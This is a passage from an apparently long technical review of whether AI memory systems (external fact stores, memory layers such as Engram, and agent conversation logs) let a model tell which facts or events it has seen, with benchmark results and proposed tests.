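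To judge whether it has seen something before, the system would first have to identify which article to try. In the experiments, the researchers chose the right one. Trying all 6 million would produce about 6 false alarms per question even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The system also couldn't recognize an unseen article by finding an empty slot, because any title selects some sinks, even the title of an article that was never written, and those sinks will contain traces of other articles. Retrieval data structures have the same weakness.

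*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes an Apple system that also keeps the separated knowledge in trained weights. A central model always runs, and the system adds blocks to it from a memory bank with four levels. Training uses each block less often than the central model, by a factor of 16^*l* at level *l*, which reaches 65,536 at the deepest level. Deep blocks therefore get few updates, mostly from similar texts, which protects rare facts from being overwritten. Common knowledge collects nearer the top. This design should help a model remember obscure facts, but a block of weights has no separate entry for each fact, so a program can't check whether a particular one is there.

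### Deleting a fact

Facts are easy to remove from an external store. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They deleted the entries for 5% of the data and compared the model with one that had never learned that 5%. The two did not differ significantly on a statistical test, and deletion left the model's other abilities intact. A leading method that retrains the weights instead also passed the test, but it reduced the model's general usefulness more. Co-LMLM passed the same test after entries were deleted from its store.

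Invented authors are an easy case for deletion because earlier training can't have put anything about them in the weights. A real fact may appear in hundreds of documents, and Co-LMLM's store has an entry for each place where the annotators marked it. To remove the fact, someone would have to find and delete every entry.

A model passes this test if it behaves like one that was never trained on facts about the authors. Such a model may well invent an answer when asked about them, so a system can pass by producing new falsehoods in place of the deleted facts, without ever answering "I don't know".

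Deleting a fact from the store also deletes the record that the system once saw it. If someone removes the entry for the Marl Bridge, the system can correctly report that it has no entry, but it would be wrong to say that it had never seen the fact. Keeping a list of deleted facts would solve this, but could defeat the purpose of deleting them.

### Deciding when to look

A store can't help if the model doesn't search it. Feldman and colleagues forced Co-LMLM to make a lookup before each answer, using whatever query its internal state produced. Scores rose in nearly every comparison. The largest gain, 9.3 percentage points, was on T-REx for a model with 135 million weights. For the larger model trained on web text, SimpleQA rose from 21.7% to 27.6%.

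Forcing a lookup can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. It did so on 63 of the 1,399 PopQA questions, while correcting wrong answers on 101. Zhao and colleagues' results already include some help in triggering lookups. The researchers raised the scores of the tokens that form a lookup when their models wrote biographies, and they forced a lookup at the missing word on T-REx.

Feldman and colleagues also examined 100 of the PopQA questions in detail. The larger model answered 55 correctly. In 12 cases, it never looked up the requested fact. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, for example, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. In one case, it found the answer but did not state it.

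In the remaining 32 cases, the model made a lookup at the right point but didn't get the right answer. At most 88 of the 100 questions involved a lookup at the right point, so at least 36% of those lookups failed. For example, when asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer's name and then described a photography magazine. Some questions were ambiguous. Several books are called *Rage*, and the model named the author of the wrong one.

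For an ordinary user, such an error may be worse than an unsupported guess because it comes with a source. The entry about the cinematographer is real and may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the question. If a system treated every accepted lookup as proof that it had seen the requested fact, it would produce a false alarm whenever that fact was not in the store. Feldman and colleagues couldn't always check whether the requested fact was in the store.

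### When the store has no entry

Zhao and colleagues argue that asking an LMLM about something outside its database causes "detectable lookup failures". A program can detect these failures by recording when the best similarity falls below 0.6, but the model never learned how to respond to them. When a lookup fails while the model is writing a biography, it continues after the word "unknown". On T-REx, it goes back to ordinary word prediction. The researchers leave better handling of failures to future work.

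The threshold also misses some failures. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the LMLM looked up the year he joined a club and got the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. It then wrote "2013". Later it looked up the manager under whom he became a regular player, got "Japan national team", and wrote "Shinji Ono". These entries probably passed the threshold because they were about the right person, even though they didn't contain the requested facts. The problem is the same as with Astrid Lindgren's dentist, except that here the lookup appeared to succeed.

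Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 lookups on T-REx, and five failed because the database had no suitable entry. They don't report how the model answered in those cases.

Co-LMLM uses an entry from its store only if the similarity is at least 0.7. Otherwise, it answers from its weights, which Feldman and colleagues intend as a way to cover facts missing from the store. This is reasonable for a system meant to answer as many questions as possible, but in the two-store proposal, the program around the model would have to mark such an answer as a guess. The mark would be easy to add because the program already detects whether the search found an entry, though it would be only as reliable as that search.

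As with ordinary retrieval, wrong matches may become more common as the store grows. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for a model that picks one stored fact for each question. Feldman and colleagues found little sign of it when they enlarged their store from 240 million to 2.2 billion entries. Co-LMLM became only slightly worse at predicting simple encyclopedia articles. But Wikipedia probably covered most of the facts in those articles, so the store usually contained the right entry as well as wrong ones. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when a fact is missing from the store.

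### The missing test

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues report how often their systems accept a stored entry as a match when the fact being asked about is known to be absent. A fairly simple experiment could measure this. Researchers could choose several thousand facts from the store at random and delete half of them, including every reworded copy, so that the deleted facts would be about as obscure and as easy to guess as the rest. For each fact, they would ask several differently worded questions and record how similar the closest entry was, whether the system accepted it, and what the system answered.

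Finding the right entry for a remaining fact would count as a hit, and accepting any entry for a deleted fact would count as a false alarm. Counting both at many thresholds would show how well the similarity scores separate remaining facts from deleted ones. So far, the researchers have reported results only at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. If the system accepted no entries for 3,000 deleted facts, they could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate for such facts was below about 0.1%.

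Random deletions alone would be too easy. The test should also ask for missing details about people the store otherwise covers well, like Lindgren's dentist, and about people whose names closely resemble others in the store. It should use stores of different sizes, since a threshold that works for a million entries may not work for a billion.

Feldman and colleagues have released their models and annotated data, so this version wouldn't require training a new model. However, the deleted facts would still have been in the training documents, and some may have leaked into the weights. To test facts that were never in the training data, researchers would have to remove the documents containing them before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did. *KARLA* (2026) is also suitable because it trains a model to use a database that the user already has. The user can list everything in that database,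 so it is easier to be sure that a fact is absent.

The researchers should give the same questions to an ordinary model that has learned to predict its own success, as in Kadavath and colleagues' work. If the ordinary model were equally good at recognizing which facts it lacked, moving facts out of the weights would have made the other model more accurate and its sources easier to check, but wouldn't have helped it know what it had seen.

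## Do memory layers inside the network record what it has seen?

A *memory layer* is a part of a neural network that looks up a few trained vectors (lists of numbers) in a very large table. Adding one lets a model recall more facts with about the same amount of computation, and two large models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, contain such tables. But the lookup returns numbers for every question, including questions about things the model never read. The signals that come with those numbers mostly reflect how useful the numbers are for predicting the next word. People also can't read the table's entries, whereas they can read the entries in the stores that Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues built.

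### How a network searches its own table

Many later memory layers follow the design that Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, described. Each slot in the table has a *key*, which the layer uses to find the slot, and a *value*, which it retrieves. Both are lists of trained weights. To search the table, the layer turns its current internal state into a query **q** and looks for the keys that match it best. It keeps a few slots, 32 in the main experiments, and gives slot *i* the weight

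*w*ᵢ = e^(**q** · **k**ᵢ) / Σ e^(**q** · **k**ⱼ)

where **k**ᵢ is the slot's key and the sum runs over the slots it kept. The output is the weighted sum of their values:

**y** = Σ *w*ᵢ**v**ᵢ

Comparing the query with a million keys for every word would be slow, so Lample and colleagues build each key, called a *product key*, from two halves. Combining 1,024 first halves with 1,024 second halves gives about a million keys. The layer compares the first half of the query with all the first halves and the second half with all the second halves, then keeps the best 32 from each set. The 32 best full keys must be among the combinations of these, so the layer finds them with hundreds of times less work. A 12-layer network with one such memory predicted news text better than a 24-layer network without one, and ran about twice as fast.

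The weights always add up to one, however badly the keys match. If the three best keys score 9, 8 and 7, their slots get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If they score −1, −2 and −3, the weights are the same. A question about a bridge the model never read about therefore retrieves a value, just as a question about the Eiffel Tower does. The nearest neighbour language model also loses information about how close the match is when it turns distances into probabilities.

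The search is also unlikely to select an unused slot. Lample and colleagues wanted their models to use nearly 100% of the slots, since unused ones waste capacity, and they added a step that spreads queries more widely over the table. A program could still record the raw scores, and a low best score might indicate unfamiliar input. But training rewards the layer only for retrieving values that improve the model's predictions, and does nothing to lower the scores for facts the model hasn't seen.

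### More facts, but no "nothing found"

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta enlarged this design in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). Their version, Memory+, has three memory layers that share one memory table with up to 64 million slots and 128 billion weights. The table below shows how it affected the performance of a model with 1.3 billion weights on two sets of factual questions. A *mixture of experts*, a common alternative, also adds weights with little extra computation because it uses only some parts of the network for each word.

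| Model | Total weights | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

With the largest table, the small model came close to Llama 2, which took ten times as much computation to train. The gains were smaller for a model with 8 billion weights. After a trillion tokens of training, Memory+ raised its score from 25.2 to 27.1 on Natural Questions and from 63.6 to 68.2 on TriviaQA. These scores count only right answers, so they don't show whether the models became better at recognizing what they didn't know.

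Memory+ has a gate that scales the retrieved values before they reach the rest of the network. But like SPALM's gate, it can't detect a failed lookup, because the layer computes the gate from its own input, without using how well the keys matched.

Berges and colleagues also tried adding one extra slot, with a fixed key and value, to the slots that the search selected. If the extra key always scored 0 and the two best ordinary keys scored 5 and 4, the extra slot would get less than 1% of the weight. If the ordinary keys scored −1 and −2, it would get about 67%, which a program could read as "nothing found". The researchers added the slot to improve training, not to detect missing facts, and dropped it because it slowed training and its small benefits weren't consistent in larger models.

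Earlier in 2024, the company Lamini had claimed that "memory experts", parts of a network devoted to particular facts, could remove hallucinations. Better storage can prevent errors about the stored facts, but not guesses about facts the model never read. Berges and colleagues more cautiously hoped that new training methods for memory layers would lead to less forgetting and fewer hallucinations. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting with *sparse memory finetuning*, which teaches a model new facts by changing only a small part of its memory table. This limits interference, as the hippocampus does in complementary learning systems theory, but it doesn't give the model a list of what it has learned.

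### A table with a row for every phrase

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory layer from DeepSeek that computes addresses directly from the text instead of searching for matching keys. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Eight hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers, each for a separate table. If every word is one token, a model that has just read "the Marl Bridge" fetches eight rows for "Marl Bridge" and eight more for "the Marl Bridge".

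Engram joins these rows into one long list and computes two shorter lists from it, **k** and **v**. It then computes a gate between 0 and 1,

*α* = *σ*(**h** · **k** / √*d*)

and adds *α***v** to the model's internal state. Here **h** is the state before the lookup, which reflects the earlier text as well as the last few words, *d* is the length of the lists, and *σ* is the function that SPALM's gate uses. Engram rescales **h** and **k** to a standard size first. The gate is meant to close when the retrieved rows don't fit the context, for example because a phrase has several meanings or different phrases share a row.

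Engram uses several hash functions to look up rows in a table, much as a Bloom filter looks up bits. A 0 in a Bloom filter proves that an item is new, but no row in Engram can. Any sequence of tokens has a row, even if the model has never seen it, and in a large model, training on other sequences will have changed nearly all of the rows.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in its Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model now looks up four-token sequences too. Many sequences share each row of a table. Each table has about 16 million rows, while the model's vocabulary allows nearly 10 billion different pairs of tokens, or about 600 per row. The training data contained 45 trillion tokens. If only 160 million different sequences had been assigned to a table's rows at random, about one row in 22,000 would have remained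 untouched.

Two phrases will rarely share all eight rows, so Engram can still give them different results. But it lacks a stored check that a phrase's rows were ever trained on that phrase, like the short hash that Dietzfelbinger and Pagh add to a retrieval data structure. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the same limitation. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes 51 billion weights in similar tables, which also use hashing and a gate.

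### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues tested what Engram contributes by blocking its output in a trained model with 27 billion weights. The model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. They conclude that the model stores facts mainly in Engram.

The test shows that the model depends on the table, but it doesn't show exactly what the table holds. The model always had Engram during training, so it never learned to work without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training and testing, and therefore concentrate on the kinds of test with the clearest results.

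The table might also help the model identify names, while the rest of the network stores much of the information about them. Cheng and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which an ordinary model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its first layers represent the last word as the country, later layers represent a royal title, and the model identifies Diana only around the sixth layer. A table could supply this identification at once. Blocking the table would then ruin answers about Diana even if every fact about her life were stored elsewhere.

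Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in *Let the Gate Decide*. When they set the tables to zero, the model's score on PopQA fell from about 52% to 16%, close to what small GPT-2 models got on a version of the same test, probably by guessing. The answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. So even with nothing in its memory, the model often answered instead of reporting that it had found nothing.

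### Is an open gate a sign of familiarity?

Engram's gate is the most promising signal in these designs because it compares the retrieved rows with the context. Cheng and colleagues show it opening at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and of set phrases such as "By the way". The gate looks much like the features for known names that Ferrando and colleagues found in ordinary models. But the model has eight gate values for every token, and not all are easy to interpret. Cheng and colleagues displayed the ones that best fitted this pattern.

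Chen and colleagues measured the gates more systematically. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens, the rows for "The" came up about half a million times, and the rows for the title at most 15 times. In every layer and type of text they measured, rows that came up more often tended to have lower gates, though sometimes the relationship was very weak. A familiarity signal should grow stronger with repetition, or at least not weaken.

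This makes sense if the gate measures how much the table can add. The rest of the network can handle "The" without help, but it may need the table for an obscure novel. The gate also changes with context, even when the phrase stays the same. Chen and colleagues calculated that the combined strength of the gates for one "a good" row was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". The model had seen "a good" equally often in both cases.

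The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number. This lowered the PopQA score by 3.9 percentage points overall, by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects, and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. They then tested the two uses of each row separately. Accuracy didn't fall when they used the compressed rows only to compute the gates, but it fell by 4.0 points when they used them only for the values that the gates let through.

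The compression had therefore damaged the model's stored knowledge while leaving the gates almost unchanged. The original model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, and the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist. Losing a fact through compression isn't the same as never having seen it, but gates that barely change when stored information is lost are unlikely to be a good test of whether the information is there.

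The gates might still have a weaker use, as a sign that a phrase itself is new. The training data of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about 390,000 times larger than the sample in which Chen and colleagues counted rows, so a sequence that never appeared in the sample could have appeared thousands of times in training. A better test would compare the gates for rare names that were in the training text with those for invented names made of equally unusual tokens. Researchers would need a model with public training data, and they could train a small one using the code Cheng and colleagues have released.

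Even if the gate passed this test, it would recognize phrases, not facts. The rows for "Marl Bridge" are the same whether someone asks for its opening year or its architect. In the sentence "The Marl Bridge, which carries the valley road, opened in 1934", the name and the year are too far apart for any lookup to cover both. An open gate at "Marl Bridge" could therefore cause the same mistake that the known-name features cause with Astrid Lindgren's dentist.

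### Random tables and closed gates

A table can even be useful without storing anything from the training data. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to a model that generates pictures one token at a time (*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*). They trained one version normally and another with the table filled with random numbers that never changed. The normal version scored 2.43 and the one with the random table scored 2.53 on FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better).

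Random rows probably work as labels. The same pair of tokens always retrieves the same numbers, and the rest of the network can learn to use them. This also explains why changing a table after training is so harmful. When Wang and colleagues put random numbers into a table that had been trained normally, the token the model had ranked first fell to about 1,300th place on average. So a model can depend heavily on a table that doesn't store its knowledge, which weakens the evidence from switching Engram off.

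The gate's trained values mattered little in the image model. Fixing the gate at 0.10 for every token gave slightly better images, but closing it completely made them far worse.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language. Every version with Engram scored worse than a plain image model with the same number of weights, which had an FID of 2.02, so the table may be a poor fit for images. Generating a convincing goldfish also doesn't require recalling a specific fact, such as who wrote a particular novel. Training a language model with a fixed random table and then testing its knowledge of obscure facts would show how much the table's contents matter.

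In one attempt to add a similar table to language models, the models ended up barely using it. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Metis-1.6, two models built by a single researcher. The larger one had 1.77 billion weights in its table. By the end of the first stage of training, the average gate at each point where the table fed into either model was between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the table from the larger model barely changed its predictions, and very slightly improved them on one set of text. Vollmer released both models without their tables.

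Vollmer suggests two reasons. Earlier layers had already combined neighbouring tokens, so the table had little to add, and too many sequences shared each row. The gate may also have contributed because, unlike Engram's, it was computed only from the context and so couldn't stay open for good matches and close for bad ones. Vollmer also found that the training program had not updated the weights as intended, and warns that this could affect any conclusion about the design. Metis-1.6 is therefore weak evidence against Engram, which clearly affects the answers of much larger models.

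Training closed the gates because the table didn't improve next-word prediction, and the same could happen to a record of what the model had read. As Xu and colleagues argue, a model can discard such a record and generalize better. To make a network keep one, engineers will probably have to reward it for correctly reporting whether it has seen something before.

### Finding the rows behind a fact

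A table like this doesn't have a separate entry for each fact, but researchers can find rows that affect particular answers. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to change a fact by changing only the table. The researchers tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model that looks up short sequences of tokens.

Suppose someone wants to change the model's answer for the Marl Bridge from 1943 to 1934. The method works roughly like this:

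1. The model writes several versions of the question.
2. A program finds a change to the model's memory signal at the end of the bridge's name that makes it answer 1934 in all of them.
3. The program works out which rows each version uses at that point, and adjusts those rows together to produce the change. It avoids large changes to rows for short or common sequences, since many other questions use them.

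After 2,000 changes of this kind, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of reworded ones. Its score on unrelated questions fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%.

Cai and colleagues then cancelled the changes to the rows for the fact they were testing. Success fell almost as far as when they cancelled every change. Cancelling the same number of changes to other, randomly chosen rows had no effect. Each edited fact therefore depended on a small set of rows that the program could identify.

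The method puts each new fact in chosen rows, but ordinary training can spread a fact across the table and the rest of the network. The rows are also still tied to phrases, so asking about "the bridge at Marl" instead of "the Marl Bridge" might be enough to miss them. About 2% of the reworded questions used none of the changed rows, and these accounted for half of the failures on reworded questions. Conversely, more than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when a question used a changed row. A program that relied on changed rows to judge whether the model had seen a fact would therefore miss some facts the model had seen and mistake some unrelated questions for ones about those facts.

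The editing program could keep a separate list of the facts it adds, with the date and source of each. Searching that list would show whether an edit had added the year of the Marl Bridge, but not whether the training data already contained it.

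## Can an AI agent with a log of its past tell what it has experienced?

An *AI agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by sending email or running programs. Many agents keep a log of their conversations and actions, with the time and source of each entry. A complete log meets most of the standard that Pink and colleagues set for episodic memory, since it records particular events after a single exposure and keeps their context. An agent that searches a complete log can usually tell whether something happened. But many agents search a shortened version, and the software that shortens and updates it often removes records of events. Agents also sometimes report events that never happened, or answer wrongly even when they have the right record.

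### How a conversation becomes a memory

A typical memory system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes down facts worth keeping, such as "the user is allergic to shellfish". Some systems also keep the original text.
2. A program condenses these facts, often into a summary with a size limit, and deletes what seems least useful.
3. When the user asks something, the system searches for related entries and puts them in the model's input, as in retrieval-augmented generation.
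4. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system overwrites the old fact, marks it as out of date, or keeps both.

Searching leaves the store unchanged, but each of the other steps can destroy part of the record.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, observed this in commercial products in August 2024. For each of 97 questions, people held three to six conversations with ChatGPT or with Coze, a chatbot platform, then asked the question in a new conversation. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it could read the conversations directly, but 58% when it relied on ChatGPT's memory feature and 33% when it relied on Coze's. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the conversations continued. Coze often failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly, as when someone reveals that they have bought a car by asking about insurance.

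Those products have since changed, but *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found similar losses in newer designs. Spencer generated dated facts about fictional users, then had a language model write chats and emails containing them, so the right answers were known in advance. Six of the users had nine weeks of history. The table shows how well four designs answered questions about the oldest material and about all of it.

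| Memory design | Oldest material, week 3 | Oldest material, week 9 | All questions, week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a size limit | 96% | 72% | 78% |
| Embedding search, nothing deleted | 89% | 70% | 75% |
| Graph of facts and their sources | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| Graph, event records and summary together | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The summary lost old facts because the program deleted them to stay within the limit. A model that read the whole history answered 160 of 162 questions about the oldest material correctly. Embedding search did as badly as the summary, even though it deleted nothing, because newer entries on similar subjects crowded the old ones out of the results. A user would see the same failure in both cases, but a better search could fix only the second.

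Some events were never stored as events. None of the language models wrote dated entries about what had happened unless the software required them to. Designs that extracted facts and then discarded the original episodes could no longer answer questions about the past, a failure much like source amnesia in people.

Errors in recording facts matter too. The more careful of two recording methods stored 84.5% of the facts correctly, and the other 74.6%. When the store had distorted or missed a fact, questions about it failed 24% of the time, compared with 2% when the store had it right. Recording errors may not explain all of this difference, because some facts may be harder to record and harder to answer questions about. Updates can also remove correct facts even when they work as designed. In one case, the software stored a permanent allergy as part of the user's current state of health, and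 later replaced it with a record of a passing cold.

Keeping the source also helps an agent separate what it has read from what is true. Spencer planted one dubious claim, such as an unpaid bill, among the messages of each of 14 users. The graph stored each one as a claim made by its sender, and the agent never repeated one as fact. Two designs that rewrote everything as plain summaries each repeated the claim as fact for 2 of the 14 users. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, but an agent can't tell a claim from a fact if its summary drops "according to this email".

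### Questions about things that never happened

LongMemEval contains something close to a test of the seen-before judgment. It has 500 questions, each about a history of conversations between a user and an assistant. The standard history has about 115,000 tokens, and a larger version has 500 conversations and 1.5 million tokens. Wu and colleagues altered 30 of the questions so that they are about something the user never mentioned, and the right response to these is "I don't know".

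*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems on the whole test range from 68% to 85%. These scores barely measure false alarms, because the altered questions, on which a system should abstain, make up only 6% of the test. A system could invent an answer to every one of them and still score 94%. There are also only 30 altered questions, too few to establish that a system is reliable. Even if it abstained on all 30, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

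The *Episodic Memory Benchmark* (Huet, Houidi and Rossi, 2025) has many more questions of this kind. Its text is an artificial book of 200 chapters, about 103,000 tokens long. Each chapter describes an event with a date, a place, a person and an action, and the same people and places appear in several chapters. A question might ask for every date and place a certain person spoke at a scientific conference. Of the 686 questions, 180 have no matching event in the book.

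In *Beyond Fact Retrieval*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues tried six ways of giving GPT-4o access to the book. The only right answer to each of the 180 questions is that no such event happened, so the share of wrong answers should roughly equal the rate of false "remembering".

| Method | Named an event when none matched | Found the event when one matched | Share found when six or more matched |
|---|---|---|---|
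| Whole book in the prompt | 16% | 78% | 23% |
| Embedding search | 9% | 86% | 62% |
| HippoRAG2 | 17% | 82% | 68% |
| LightRAG | 5% | 72% | 46% |
| GraphRAG | 5% | 76% | 54% |
| Generative Semantic Workspace | 2% | 86% | 82% |

HippoRAG2, LightRAG and GraphRAG all link related pieces of text in a network. With LightRAG and GraphRAG, the model invented fewer events than with plain embedding search, but it also missed more real ones, as if they had only raised its threshold for answering "seen". The Generative Semantic Workspace, which Rajesh and colleagues designed, did at least as well as the others in every column of the results, so it seems to give the model a better signal.

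To build the Workspace, GPT-4o notes who took part in each event, in what role, where and when, and then merges these notes into one running record. A program looks up the names in a question by simple text matching and gives the model short summaries about those people. Unlike nearest-neighbour search, this matching returns nothing for a name that isn't in the record, which may explain the low rate of false memories.

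The 2% may be optimistic for other kinds of question. Rajesh and colleagues say the 180 questions have no matching cues in the book. That probably makes them easier than questions about a familiar person's missing details, such as the name of Astrid Lindgren's dentist. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes with any of the six methods.

### Confident errors and needless abstentions

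The most accurate design in Spencer's test gave 972 answers about the six users and abstained only 8 times. Of the 972 answers, 132 were wrong, and 124 of those (93.9%) were specific false statements. Embedding search abstained 98 times, and 62.7% of its errors were specific false statements.

*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, calls this share of errors the "hallucination rate". The name is misleading, because the rate can rise when a system improves. Spencer's best design answered 12.8% of all questions with false statements, compared with 17.0% for embedding search, but its users get less warning when an answer is wrong.

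Telling a model to abstain can make it abstain too often. In an exploratory experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the prompt encouraged a model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. The model received 74 questions about facts that had changed, each with only the latest record. It answered 28 correctly and said "UNKNOWN" to the other 46. With the old record included as well, it gave 11 correct answers, 16 out-of-date ones and 45 replies of "UNKNOWN".

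All five steps that retrieval depends on can also fail in an agent's memory, and a direct question may not reveal the failure. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested systems that had stored a fact about the user many conversations earlier. Most recalled the fact almost perfectly when asked for it, but when a question depended on the fact without mentioning it, the search brought it into the model's input in only 0.8–12% of runs. One system could state that the user was allergic to tree nuts, but it recommended macarons, which contain almonds.

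### Exact keys and consistent names

Similarity search becomes less reliable as a store grows. One alternative is to give each fact an exact address. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, compared the two methods on 16,309 facts from Wikipedia. They stored each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "France; capital; Paris", and searched for it with an ordinary question.

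Embedding search put the right fact first 45.7% of the time and among the first ten 88% of the time. In a smaller comparison, it found 98% of the facts in a store of 100 and 88% in a store of 1,000. When the store held the original Wikipedia sentences, it put the right one first only 4.1% of the time. The encoder was small, and a better one would probably raise these figures, but entries that are nearly identical remain a problem. With 10,000 laboratory measurements such as "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210", which differ only in a few digits and the property measured, embedding search found the right one 28% of the time.

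The exact method hashes the subject and relation and uses the result as the fact's address. It retrieved the right fact 100% of the time at every size, but the program already had the exact subject and relation, while embedding search had to start from a question in plain English. Still, an empty address means there is no entry, so the program doesn't need a similarity threshold to detect a missing fact.

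This method, like a filter that records facts in a standard form, works only if a fact always gets the same name. If a model files a birthplace under "was_born_in" and later searches for "birth_place", the program will report that it has no record.

Zahn and colleagues tested how consistently language models name relations. They gave three models ten statements, one at a time, and asked them to convert each into structured data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the expected name 70% of the time, GPT-5.2 60% and GPT-4o-mini 50%. Showing all ten statements together raised the two GPT models' scores by 10 percentage points but did not improve Claude's. If a system used the expected name 70% of the time when storing a fact and, independently, 70% of the time when looking it up, it would use that name both times in 49% of cases.

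The paper presents this as a flaw in commercial products such as the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude, but it didn't test those products. The researchers used the underlying models through their programming interfaces, without the settings that force a model to choose from a fixed list of names. They also tested only ten statements. Because the score compares each name with the one the researchers expected, a model that always wrote "was_born_in" would lose points even though using that name consistently does no harm.

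A fixed list of relations prevents this kind of drift, but someone has to draw it up in advance, and an agent will keep meeting facts that don't fit it. The list also doesn't show whether "the bridge at Marl" and "the Marl Bridge" are the same bridge.

### Ignoring or misusing a correct memory

An agent can still answer wrongly after its memory system has stored and found the right fact. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, put correct notes in the prompts of five openly available models with 8 to 27 billion weights. Suppose one of the notes says that the Marl Bridge opened in 1934. They found three kinds of mistake:

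- A model may ignore the note and answer 1943, because that is the year in its weights. When the weights held an outdated answer, the models gave it 5–46% of the time.
- A model may apply the note to the wrong thing and answer 1934 when asked about a different bridge. On one set of questions that the models could answer correctly without a note, adding a note about something similar made them give its answer 5–24% of the time.
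- A model may confuse versions. When the store held both an original fact and its replacement, one model gave the original in 53% of its answers about changed facts.

The notes came from collections of made-up changes to facts that models already know, so a model that ignored a note was often rejecting a false claim. Models might more readily accept a believable update, such as a user's new address. The made-up content does less to excuse a model that applied a note about one bridge to another.

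Making a model rely more on its notes would reduce the first mistake but increase the second. Zhao and Wu instead add one of two small adjustments to the model's internal state, making it either follow the note or answer as if the note weren't there. To choose, a program computes how strongly the question matches the note and compares the result with a threshold. Each note has its own threshold, halfway between the weakest match among questions about its subject and the strongest match among similar questions about other subjects.

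This is a small recognition test for every memory. With the adjustments, the models returned to outdated answers at most 1.5% of the time and misapplied notes 1–7% of the time. In a store of 300 notes, checking each retrieved note this way raised the share of unrelated questions that one model still answered correctly from 65% to 97%. But the check depends on finding the note's subject in the question, so it rejected relevant notes in ordinary conversation, where people often don't name the subject. A version based on similar meanings helped only a little.

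*Learning When to Remember* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. A controller decides whether to put a retrieved memory into the prompt. When the researchers removed the option to leave a memory out, wrongly inserted memories rose from 0% to 17.5%.

A simpler remedy for version confusion is to retire the old note when a new one replaces it. On one model, this reduced outdated answers about changed facts from 54.7% to 10.0%, and on another from 48.0% to zero. However, a model has to judge whether a new statement replaces an old one. The first model missed 14% of real updates, and the second wrongly retired 34% of notes when the store held many facts about each subject. An agent that no longer searches those notes could wrongly report that it was never told what they contain.

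### Choosing the version that was true at the time

Retiring an old fact is no help when someone asks what used to be true. If a user preferred Boston in March and Seattle in June, an agent should be able to give either answer, depending on the date in question. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tested whether a model could learn to do this in its weights. (The method has no connection with DeepSeek's Engram.)

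The researchers trained small sets of additional weights on dated, invented facts and supplied the current time as a list of numbers. They then asked each question twice, once for a time before the fact changed and once for a time after, and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. Each relevant fact was seven days old at the time of the question, an age they had left out of training.

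Two versions of the weight-based method got 0 of 62 pairs right. The same underlying model got 59 right when it had the dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when a program retrieved four dated records for each question. The additional weights had reproduced 92 of 100 facts in an earlier test, so the weight-based method failed because the model hadn't learned when each fact applied, not because it had forgotten the facts.

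Retrieval succeeded largely because an ordinary program compared the dates and discarded every record written after the time in question before searching. With this filter, retrieval got 88% of pairs right. In an earlier test without it, retrieval got 9% right, mostly because the model gave the newer value even when the question was about the earlier time. The experiment used a single model with 3 billion weights and facts of a single age, so a better way of training dates into weights may exist. A stored date needs no training, provided that updates leave the old record in place.

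How the store presents that record also matters. In Spencer's size-limited summary, the entry for a new value included the old one, and the agent answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly. With the graph, which kept the old and new values as separate dated entries, it answered 72 correctly.

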